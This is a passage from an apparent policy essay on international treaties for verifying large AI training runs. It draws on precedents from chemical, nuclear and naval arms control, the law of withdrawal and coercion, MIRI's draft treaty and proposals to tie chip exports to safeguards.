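Drafters could not simply copy these rules for compute. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects trade secrets and leaves the tanks and pipes in view, but at a data centre it would hide what the inspectors had come to check. Drafters would need a narrower test that did not reveal the model or the data, such as whether a given server is taking part in a large training run.

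Random selection would transfer much better. Suppose a site in B has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and B secretly uses 29,000 of the chips for a run above the threshold. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours, according to a guide on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, so a team checking every server would have to inspect about 150 an hour around the clock. But if inspectors pick 20 servers at random, each has a 71% chance of not being used for the run, and the chance that none of them is used for it is 0.71^20, or about 0.1%. Inspectors could be nearly certain of detecting the run while checking less than 1% of the servers.

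This works only if the run is still going and B cannot stop it or move it before the inspectors choose. It also needs a test that both sides trust to check each server, and nobody has yet shown that such a test would hold up against a determined government.

### How much of a run could finish first

Suppose state A suspects that state B is carrying out an undeclared 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 chips. At a steady pace, the cluster would complete 1% of the run, or 10^24 FLOP, each day.

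The chemical convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to an undeclared site. They may spend 36 hours getting to the site and another 72 hours negotiating over its perimeter. At most declared sites the limit is about 27 hours. Borrowed for compute, the existing time limits would have these effects:

| Time limit | Share of the run | Training compute |
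|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (notice under the Additional Protocol) | 1% | 10^24 FLOP |
| 27 hours (chemical inspection, declared site) | about 1.1% | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 108 hours (chemical inspection, undeclared site) | 4.5% | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 days (request to arrival under the test-ban treaty) | 6% | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 24 days (Iran deal) | 24% | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

With a 108-hour delay, B could finish the run before the inspectors got in only if they arrived after the middle of day 96. With a 24-day delay, it could do so if the request came on day 76 or later.

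The percentages depend on B taking 100 days. With ten times as many chips, B could complete the same run in ten days. The 108-hour delay would then cover 45% of it, and B could complete two whole runs within the Iranian timetable.

Lost evidence may matter more than the extra operations. B learns of a chemical inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands and has about five days in all. It could stop the run, delete the logs, load an innocent customer workload and copy the model to another site. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Under the chemical rules, inspectors may examine lorries leaving the site but not people walking out.

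Delay does less damage to nuclear inspections than to inspections of AI compute. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated part of it, yet the samples they eventually took still contained particles of enriched uranium. Once the data from a computation is erased, the chip holds no comparable trace of it.

But B could not easily remove 29,000 chips, the cooling plant or the power lines in five days. These would show that B had a large cluster, though not what B did with it. If a treaty required states to declare every large cluster as well as every large run, inspectors who arrived late could therefore still find an undeclared cluster. Tamper-evident logs inside the chips would be better still, if engineers could make them reliable.

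### North Korea, 1993

The IAEA's attempt to inspect two sites in North Korea shows what can happen when a state no longer wants to keep its promise. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. That May it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the separation.

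On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, claiming that they were military facilities unconnected to its nuclear programme and objecting to the agency's use of a hostile country's intelligence. On 25 February the board looked at the photographs and called on North Korea to give access without delay.

North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider and let the inspectors in, but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, after talks with the United States and a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that its withdrawal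 took effect the next day. The inspectors never got into the two sites.

North Korea's refusal remained unlawful after it gave notice of withdrawal. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state must give three months' notice before leaving, and under INFCIRC/153 its safeguards agreement lasts as long as it is a party to the treaty. North Korea therefore still owed the agency access throughout that spring. But the agency had no power to force its way in, so North Korea only had to keep inspectors out until the notice period ended.

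### Leaving the treaty

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes that a state cannot leave on its own, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state has to give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause, and the UN Secretary-General answered that it could do so only if every other party agreed.

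A compute treaty without an exit would give inspectors the firmest legal footing, but few governments would ratify one. Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state itself makes that decision, but it has to explain its reasons, and others may dispute them. The United States, Britain and Russia openly questioned whether North Korea's reasons in 1993 met the test.

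The notice periods in these clauses suit weapons that take years to build. The chemical convention requires 90 days and the test-ban treaty six months. Suppose B gives 90 days' notice and starts a 100-day run the same morning. When the treaty stops binding B, the run has reached 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and B crosses it ten days later as a non-party. If the treaty covered only runs that had already passed 10^26 FLOP, B would not have violated it. Drafters could close this gap by requiring states to declare any run planned to exceed the threshold before it starts. Six months' notice would also help, as would a compulsory inspection whenever a state announced its withdrawal.

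None of this would stop a government that was willing to break the law, as North Korea was. A longer notice period gives the other parties time to react, which may be the most a withdrawal clause can do. The right to withdraw makes consent more meaningful, because a state that stays in has chosen to. But it also means that B's right to inspect A lasts only as long as A wants to remain a party.

### Rules that change after ratification

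The simplest rule is that a state's duties change only with its consent. INFCIRC/153 follows this rule by requiring both the state and the agency to agree to any amendment. The drawback for a compute treaty is that algorithms improve every year, so a threshold that needed a new round of ratifications could be out of date before it took effect.

Other treaties separate technical details from the main obligations. In the test-ban treaty, adding a new monitoring technology requires a formal amendment, which any member can block by voting against it. Moving a monitoring station is only a technical change, but it needs the agreement of the states directly affected.

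The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets its members change the list of controlled chemicals without ratification. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change binds all members. If a member objects, the full membership decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Members first changed the list in November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents after the attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The convention expressly excludes the rules on challenge inspections from this procedure, so members consented in advance to additions to the list but not to new powers for inspectors in those inspections.

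A compute treaty could copy that division. A technical body would revise the threshold, while any new power for inspectors, such as access to a model's parameters, would need a formal amendment. The analogy is imperfect, because lowering the threshold can change a treaty far more than adding a few chemicals. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 2,900 chips could reach it in 100 days, so inspectors would have a claim to visit many previously exempt sites.

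A treaty can let a state that objects to a new rule opt out, or it can bind that state anyway. Under the whaling convention of 1946, a member that objects in time is not bound, so Norway could lawfully continue whaling after the moratorium of 1982. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a large enough majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the decision also binds the minority. An opt-out preserves the state's consent, but it would defeat the purpose of a compute threshold if one state stayed at 10^26 FLOP while another moved to 10^25. The first state could then train models without inspection that the second could train only with it.

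A majority decision without an opt-out comes closer to subordination, because other states can then enlarge state A's duties against its will. A's earlier consent to the procedure makes the result lawful, but it is easier to call the new duty A's own choice if the treaty set limits on such changes. The treaty could allow the technical body to move the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but only in response to measured improvements in algorithms. A would then know the worst case when it ratified, which it could not if the body were free to set any threshold for any reason.

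As a further safeguard, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that loses a vote on a technical change can leave before the change binds it if it believes its supreme interests are at stake. The change normally takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of its approval, while withdrawal takes 90 days.

### When the same data reveal more

A duty to accept inspection can become more intrusive while the treaty's text stays the same. Daley argues in a 2026 article for the defence magazine War on the Rocks that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that limiting that exposure leaves doubts about compliance. Better AI analysis helps a monitor detect a forbidden run, but it also helps the monitor infer information that the treaty was not meant to disclose. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then cite the remaining doubts to demand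 still more assurance.

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to verify a state's compliance can also reveal to a rival where to strike. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this problem is greatest where forbidden work looks like permitted work and takes place in the same buildings. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A data centre falls between the two, because it is large and visible but can mix civilian and secret work.

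To test the argument, Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute. To check whether a run stayed below that amount, a monitor may ask about the number of chips, how busy they were, and network traffic. The monitor could also learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are.

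Managed access protects information well during visits, because inspectors who spend 84 hours in a building and see a few randomly chosen servers learn little about how the laboratory works over a year. It does much less to protect a continuous stream of data. Daley points out that outage patterns can reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, and that a series of bare certificates can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments once somebody combines them with satellite images, hiring data and publications.

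Supporters of privacy-preserving attestation would answer that the chips can send less data. A chip could use cryptography to prove that it had taken part in no undeclared run, without revealing what it had computed. The reporting schedule would also matter. An hourly power reading gives an observer 8,760 figures per site in a year, while a quarterly answer of "compliant" or "not compliant" gives four, too few to make reconstructing a research programme easy. But this leads to the circularity that Daley describes, because four answers also give the other side little to go on if it suspects false reports, and it might then ask for a challenge inspection, which exposes more.

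Daley requires "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that they will ignore the rest. He considers it unproven that monitoring of frontier compute could achieve this against a hostile government. His argument shows that a government cannot judge how much secrecy it would lose from the treaty's list of data alone, because it also has to guess what a rival's future systems will infer from stored records. The argument leaves open whether more assurance must always mean less secrecy, since better cryptography could in principle improve both.

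Consent given in advance can expose a state to later improvements in data analysis. A state that agrees in 2027 to report its power consumption has consented to disclose those figures, so it cannot complain of a breach if a model in 2032 extracts far more from them than was possible in 2027. Deadlines for deleting the data would reduce the risk, if the state could verify the deletion. The parties could also let each data-sharing duty lapse after a few years unless they renewed it. Both would then have to decide again in light of current technology, but either could refuse to renew and escape monitoring just when the other most wanted it.

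## Unequal duties between legally equal states

When state C ratifies a treaty on compute, it may find that state A has promised less. A might open only the data centres it selects, or sit on a council that decides whose data centres to inspect. Kelsen's formula, that equal states have the same duties under the same conditions, allows a lot of this because the drafters choose the conditions. There are three main ways in which such a treaty could be unequal:

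- The text gives states different duties, for example by requiring only some of them to admit inspectors.
- Every state has the same duty, but it costs some of them far more than others.
- Some states have more votes in the body that applies the rules or changes them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known treaty that gives states different duties, and almost every state has joined it.

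### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. China first tested a device in October 1964, just over two years before the cut-off.

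All other parties, as non-nuclear-weapon states, promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them, but they may keep their own and do not have to accept safeguards.

This division is harsher than a rule that requires inspections in any state with more than 29,000 advanced chips in one place, because no state can now change whether it tested a bomb before 1967. A state comes under the chip rule by building a cluster and can leave it by dismantling one. Both rules still pass Kelsen's test.

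The five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors to some civilian sites under voluntary-offer agreements. According to the IAEA, each state gives it a list of facilities, and the agency applies safeguards in the ones it selects. The British nuclear regulator's page *Voluntary Offer Agreement* says the five made these offers because other countries feared that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The American regulator, the NRC, gives much the same reason for the US agreement.

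The agency selects very few facilities. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, counts ten in 2022: three each in France and Britain, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. The agency's conclusions about the five states are also narrow. The IAEA (2024) found only that the material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards by the state as its agreement allowed. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the same finding for the following year.

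State A could make a similar voluntary offer for compute by listing 20 data centres and letting an agency choose which to inspect. This would be fairer to C's companies, because A's companies would also bear the costs of inspection and the risk to trade secrets. But C would learn almost nothing about a cluster that A had left off the list, so voluntary offers are a poor way to check whether the state making the offer keeps its promises.

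### India's objection

India took part in the negotiations in Geneva and then refused to sign. The UN General Assembly had asked in 1965 for an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India thought the final text lacked this balance, because it barred other states from acquiring nuclear weapons while the five nuclear powers could go on building them. India exploded its first device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. After India's tests of 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

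Defenders of the treaty usually reply that each party accepted a bargain. The non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons and got three things in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises an exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The third was some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb.

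This answer is convincing on the law. A state that ratified the treaty knew about the two classes, and India, which did not ratify it, never took on the duties of a non-nuclear party. The answer is weaker on fairness, because the two halves of the bargain are not equally enforceable. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody inspects whether a government is negotiating disarmament in good faith, as Article VI requires, and the article sets no deadline.

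The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also conclude the disarmament negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, later sued Britain for failing to do so. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote ended the case on the ground that the two states had no legal dispute when it began.

India got much of what it wanted without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to civilian trade with it, after it offered to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards. India chose the reactors itself, so its position came to resemble that of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes. A non-nuclear party could reasonably ask what it had gained by accepting stricter terms. The parties to a compute treaty would face the same question if they gave a holdout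 a better deal.

### Unequal votes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives some parties more say over amendments. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's board at the time, but it binds only the parties that ratify it. The five can therefore block an amendment but cannot impose one on the other parties.

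The UN Charter goes further, since an amendment binds every member once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. The Council's decisions also bind members that have no seat on it. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Australia led an attempt by smaller states to narrow the veto. The great powers answered that there would be no organisation without the veto, and the smaller states signed the Charter anyway. However, the permanent members cannot impose a binding decision by themselves, because it needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and therefore the support of at least four elected members.

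The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, weights its members' votes. Each member gets a small number of basic votes, plus others in proportion to its quota. The quota is the amount the member pays in, and it roughly reflects the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes. The most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. But members' duties are more equal than their votes. The IMF's economists regularly examine the American economy, as they do other members' economies, and the IMF cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent.

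Weighted voting would work badly for compute because a few states own so much of it. Suppose votes are proportional to each party's share of the world's AI chips, and A has 60%, B has 30%, C has 8% and all other parties together have 2%. If a decision needs 85% of the votes, A and B can pass anything with their combined 90%. Nothing can pass unless both agree, because the remaining parties have only 40% without A and 70% without B. C's vote can therefore never change the result, even though C has the third-largest share.

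### A council of two

Such a council already exists on paper. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their limits are far lower than the 10^26 FLOP in the example of states A to D:

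- A state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and inspectors must approve the run.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and could propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director-general could change them immediately, but only for 30 days unless an Executive Council agreed to extend the change. The Council would act by consensus to appoint the director-general, approve challenge inspections and set policy. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 names the United States and China as the Council's members "initially and perhaps ultimately", though it could add others.

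An earlier draft treaty, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, looked much more like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article III, all parties would have met in a conference and elected most of the council. Article IX would have placed an international agency's own auditors in high-risk research organisations.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
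| Meeting of all parties | Conference at least once a year, one vote each | Review conference every three years |
| Council | 5 seats for the Security Council's permanent members, 10 elected for two years | The United States and China at first |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Who pays | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |
| Auditors in research organisations | From the agency | From the United States and China |

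Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council would reflect the actual distribution of power and could change the rules quickly. No treaty would work without both countries, and each would want a veto. C would also save money, since only Council members would pay.

The draft's consensus rule makes no exception for a Council member whose own site is under suspicion, so the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the state requesting a challenge inspection nor the state to be inspected may vote on it. The United States and China could still check each other in other ways, including through their intelligence services and the inspectors at declared facilities, but challenge inspections are most useful at undeclared sites. In the earlier draft, the permanent members had no veto and eight votes would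 approve an inspection if all 15 members voted, so the ten elected members could have sent inspectors to any permanent member.

### What C has consented to

Suppose states A and B are the only members of the Council, and state C has ratified the treaty. If the Council approves a challenge inspection of a building in C, C must grant access within 24 hours, even though it had no vote.

C agreed to this when it ratified, and the Council only chose the place, as a requesting state does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. C is also partly protected, because the inspectors need approval from both C and the state that requested the visit, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. C has much less influence than it would in a body to which it could be elected, but the inspection alone does not put C under the legal authority of A and B.

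The draft's rule on ordinary training runs is harder to reconcile with equality. Inspectors representing the United States and China must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, in writing and at the site, before it can begin anywhere, and either country's inspectors may refuse. An inspector from A could therefore forbid C's university to start a run that the treaty would otherwise allow. Such an order places C under another state's legal authority on Anzilotti's test, even though C consented to the treaty. A and B are in a different position because each also has inspectors in the other's data centres, while C has none in either.

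C would also be consenting to more than its government could predict. Amendments would take effect for every party as soon as the Council agreed to them, without ratification by C. If the Council found a violation, it could order C to give up hardware. C could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to disable its covered clusters or hand them over. In most treaties, a state that dislikes a new rule can leave with its assets intact.

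Under this design, A and B are rivals who can each veto the other's abuses. The veto would protect C when they disagree but do little when they share an interest, and both might be glad to keep third countries from catching up.

### One threshold, different effects

A single compute threshold avoids dividing states into separate classes. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, most states would face no inspections, because few have developers who train at that scale. Those few would bear nearly all of the burden, and they could complain that they admit inspectors while other states only read the reports.

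A lower threshold would place the burden on more states. MIRI describes 16 H100s as roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and at full speed they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Many countries that have never trained a frontier model would have to declare such clusters.

A ban on larger runs can also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their draft lets people keep using them. If a company in A finished a model at 10^26 FLOP the month before the treaty took effect, it could keep selling that model for years, while a company in C could use no more than a hundredth as much compute to train a competitor.

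Better algorithms would normally close this gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a hundredfold disadvantage disappears in a little over four years, since 3^4 is 81. But the draft also restricts the research that produces these improvements, so the gap could last much longer. The date the treaty took effect would then work somewhat like 1 January 1967, although the text would set the same limit for every state.

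The comparison is limited because A would also have to stop, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan. C's companies could still download models that others had released openly, which Scher and colleagues concede nobody can realistically prevent. How much of the lead survived would depend on how much better the closed models were and on whether A's companies were willing to sell access to them.

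The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for caps, explicitly ranked its parties, allowing the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted this, came to resent it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. States that accept a lower rank when they are weak may not accept it once they are strong enough to compete, whether or not the treaty states it.

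### The unequal treaties

China has more reason than most countries to distrust a treaty that fixes its position relative to other states. In 1842, after losing the First Opium War to Britain, it signed the Treaty of Nanjing, which ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and imposed an indemnity of 21 million silver dollars. Later agreements kept Chinese tariffs low and let British consuls try British subjects under British law for crimes committed in China. The United States, France and others obtained similar privileges, but China received no matching rights in their countries.

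In 1926 China ended its 1865 treaty with Belgium, although only Belgium had the right to reopen the terms. Belgium sued at the Permanent Court of International Justice, but the two countries negotiated a new treaty before the judges could rule on whether inequality justified China's action. Britain and the United States gave up their consular courts in China in 1943.

Chinese and Soviet jurists developed these grievances into a doctrine that unequal treaties were void, or that the weaker party could at least cancel them. Most Western lawyers rejected it, partly because its supporters never settled on a test for which treaties were unequal. Lack of reciprocity was the obvious test, but the Chinese Communists also condemned a 1946 commercial treaty that gave Americans and Chinese similar rights in each other's countries, arguing that China had too few ships and companies to use its rights.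 By that reasoning, C could call a compute treaty unequal even if A and C had the same right to inspect each other, because C lacked the experts to use its right.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties did not adopt the doctrine of unequal treaties. Coercion can make a treaty void, but unequal terms alone do not. State C could not escape MIRI's draft treaty just by proving that states A and B had kept the best powers for themselves.

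The doctrine still describes a real unfairness. A consular court gave a foreign official power on Chinese soil, and inspectors who approved training runs would likewise have power on C's soil. The inspectors' power would be greater in one respect, because they could stop C's own researchers, whereas the consuls tried mainly their own nationals. But it would cover only large training runs and would serve a purpose that C had presumably endorsed.

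Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, linked this history to AI in a conversation in New York on 25 September 2026. According to Garekar, he said that China had missed the industrial revolution, had suffered humiliation and unequal treaties as a result, and did not intend to miss out again. The Straits Times' *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit* adds that he described himself as "projecting into China's motivations" and thought China wanted a level playing field and access to technology. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, replied that China's own state-driven investment had made the field uneven.

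Neither man was arguing about whether a treaty would be valid, but Balakrishnan's account suggests why Beijing might refuse a limit that applied equally to everyone if the United States was ahead when it took effect. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, reports that Beijing wants an equal seat where AI standards are set. MIRI's draft would give China that seat and also powers over third countries, though China once objected to others holding those powers.

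### Designs that narrow the gap

A treaty could be fairer than this without imposing identical duties. The easiest improvement would be to stop Council members from voting on inspections of their own territory. The annual limit of 20 challenge inspections would then protect A and C equally, and A would have to expect some of those inspections.

Applying the same formula to every state would be fairer than giving each state the same number of routine visits. Under a formula of one visit a year for every 50,000 advanced chips, A would receive 100 visits if it had five million chips, and C would receive two if it had 100,000. Any state could work out its quota in advance.

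Rotating seats would help less than they seem to. If 100 states joined the earlier draft, the 95 without permanent seats would compete for ten places, so each would serve on average two years in every 19. C would therefore probably be absent when its own case came up. The Covenant of the League of Nations dealt with this by requiring the Council to invite a member to sit on it whenever it discussed something that specially affected that member. The UN Charter lets such a state join the Security Council's discussion but not vote. The Charter's rule would suit inspections better, because a vote under a consensus rule would let C block its own inspection.

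Weighted voting could also give small states some influence. Suppose 20 parties share 30% of the votes equally and the other 70% are divided according to chips, in the proportions given earlier. A and B would then have 66% together instead of 90%, and would need the support of parties holding another 19% to reach the 85% majority. The IMF's basic votes work the same way but make up only about 5.5% of the total.

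Drafters who want separate classes of states can make the classes temporary and let states move between them. The Montreal Protocol originally gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits if they each used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year. A country's class depended on a figure that could change, and the weaker countries had the lighter duties.

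Sharing the benefits would address the frozen lead most directly. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join. The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that C should ask for something more specific than a promise of the fullest possible exchange. A could promise a fixed number of chip-hours a year, or access to its older models at the price its own companies pay. An inspectorate could check either promise in A while checking the training limits in C.

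## Consent under pressure, and states that do not join

A promise of cheap chip-hours, a threat to cut off its chip supply, or a threat to bomb its data centre would each give C a reason to ratify a compute treaty. C would sign the same document in each case, but only the threat of bombing would clearly invalidate its consent in law.

### Threats of force

International law used to uphold treaties that one state had forced on another. *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective* (Yáñez-Barnuevo, 2022) traces the change to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy, and especially to the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. In 1966 the jurist Taslim Elias told the International Law Commission that the old rule upholding "even treaties concluded at pistol point" was no longer acceptable.

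The Vienna Convention (FCDO, 1980) has separate rules for pressure on a person and pressure on a state. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if somebody obtained it through acts or threats against the state's representative. That would cover an agent of A who threatened to ruin C's negotiator by revealing an affair. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles.

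The Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, faced both kinds of pressure in Berlin in March 1939. German leaders browbeat him through the night, although he was ill, and Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed, and Germany made Bohemia and Moravia a protectorate.

The Convention treats coercion more severely than fraud or bribery. A state that discovers a fraud may decide to keep the treaty, or sometimes to cancel only the affected clauses. After coercion, Article 44(5) rules out saving part of the treaty. Article 45 would not prevent C from objecting even if it had admitted inspectors for a few years. But Article 52 covers only unlawful force, so a defeated aggressor cannot use it to escape a peace treaty if the victors fought lawfully.

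### The dispute over economic pressure

At the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, 19 states proposed that "force" in Article 52 should include economic or political pressure. They withdrew the proposal after strong opposition from the United States and others, according to the State Department's account in the US Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). The idea had support among the Asian and African legal advisers who met in Karachi between the conference's two sessions. AALCO's *Report of the Tenth Session* (1969) shows that most members of the AALCO sub-committee on treaties wanted to add economic and political pressure to the article, while the Japanese member preferred to leave it unchanged.

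Opponents feared that states would use such a rule to escape treaties they no longer liked. Many negotiations involve economic pressure, and no court had automatic power to decide when it had gone too far. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 827th meeting* (1966), one speaker compared open-ended wording on coercion to "signing a blank cheque", because shifting majorities in a political body would decide what it meant.

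The conference settled for a separate declaration, which the United Nations (1969) circulated to its members. It condemns using military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty "in violation of the principles of the sovereign equality of States" and of free consent. The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act, not the Convention, so it does not make any treaty void. It is still the best text to cite for a government that regards economic coercion as a breach of sovereign equality, although the wording leaves unclear whether all such pressure violates equality or whether the declaration condemns only the pressure that does.

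A year later the General Assembly returned to the subject in its *1970 Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations*. The preamble recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at a state's political independence. The main text forbids economic measures that coerce a state in order to obtain "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights". A government resisting inspection could find strong support in that wording.

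The International Court of Justice has read the customary rule against intervention much more narrowly. In the 1980s the United States stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and finally banned trade with it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the judges did not regard these measures as a breach of the rule. They reasoned that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes unless it has promised to continue. The trade ban was unlawful only because it broke a commercial treaty between the two countries.

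### From a bomb threat to a discount

These rules treat the pressure that A might put on C very differently:

| What A does | Is C's consent valid? | Is the pressure lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens to bomb C's data centre unless C ratifies | No | No |
| Stops all chip sales to C until it ratifies | Probably | Usually, unless A has promised to trade |
| Sells chips only to states that accept inspection | Yes | Yes, if A's trade agreements allow it |
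| Offers C chip-hours at half price if it ratifies | Yes | Yes |

The chip embargo is the hardest case. A government that agreed with the 19 states in Vienna would consider C's consent invalid, but C could not cancel the treaty under the text those states failed to change. C might have a stronger case under trade law, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans. The rules make an exception for essential security interests, however, and governments disagree about how far judges may review a state's use of it.

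Threatening to disable chips that C already owns would be worse than refusing to sell C more, because A would probably be threatening an unlawful act. If the shutdown would cause damage comparable to that of a bombing, for example by stopping hospitals, C could argue that A had threatened force and that Article 52 made the treaty void.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use trade conditions of this kind. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor compliance. Participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states found to comply. Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states without safeguards.

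He expects the agreement to grow out of American export controls in four phases:

1. Suppliers give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a register. Reports from six companies might be enough to begin with.
2. Suppliers document who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks for smuggling.
3. Chips must have security features, which might include location checks, limits on networking or remote enforcement.
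4. Suppliers withhold chips from states that stay out of the agency. A state that later complies can buy them again.

Belfield thinks the pressure would work because few countries make the chips and the equipment for producing them. He names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and notes that many steps in production depend on a single company. By contrast, each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Buyers also cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long, because each generation is soon out of date. The suppliers would have their own reason to cooperate, since none would want D to become a "compute haven" that undercut their safety rules as a tax haven undercuts taxes.

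The restriction would cover only a small share of chips, so C could still buy chips for cars and phones. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are advanced AI chips. Belfield concedes that states without access would try smuggling or build their own industry, and that the agreement might seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, might resent having to qualify.

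He answers critics who worry about China by saying that export controls already deny it advanced chips, while the agreement would offer a way to regain access. This is a good political argument, but it starts from a situation that the suppliers created. If A imposes an embargo and then offers to lift it in return for inspections, C has reason to see the offer as part of the threat. C would also want the promise of access in a treaty, because A can change an export rule at any time. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that sorted the world into three tiers for AI chip exports, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

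### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

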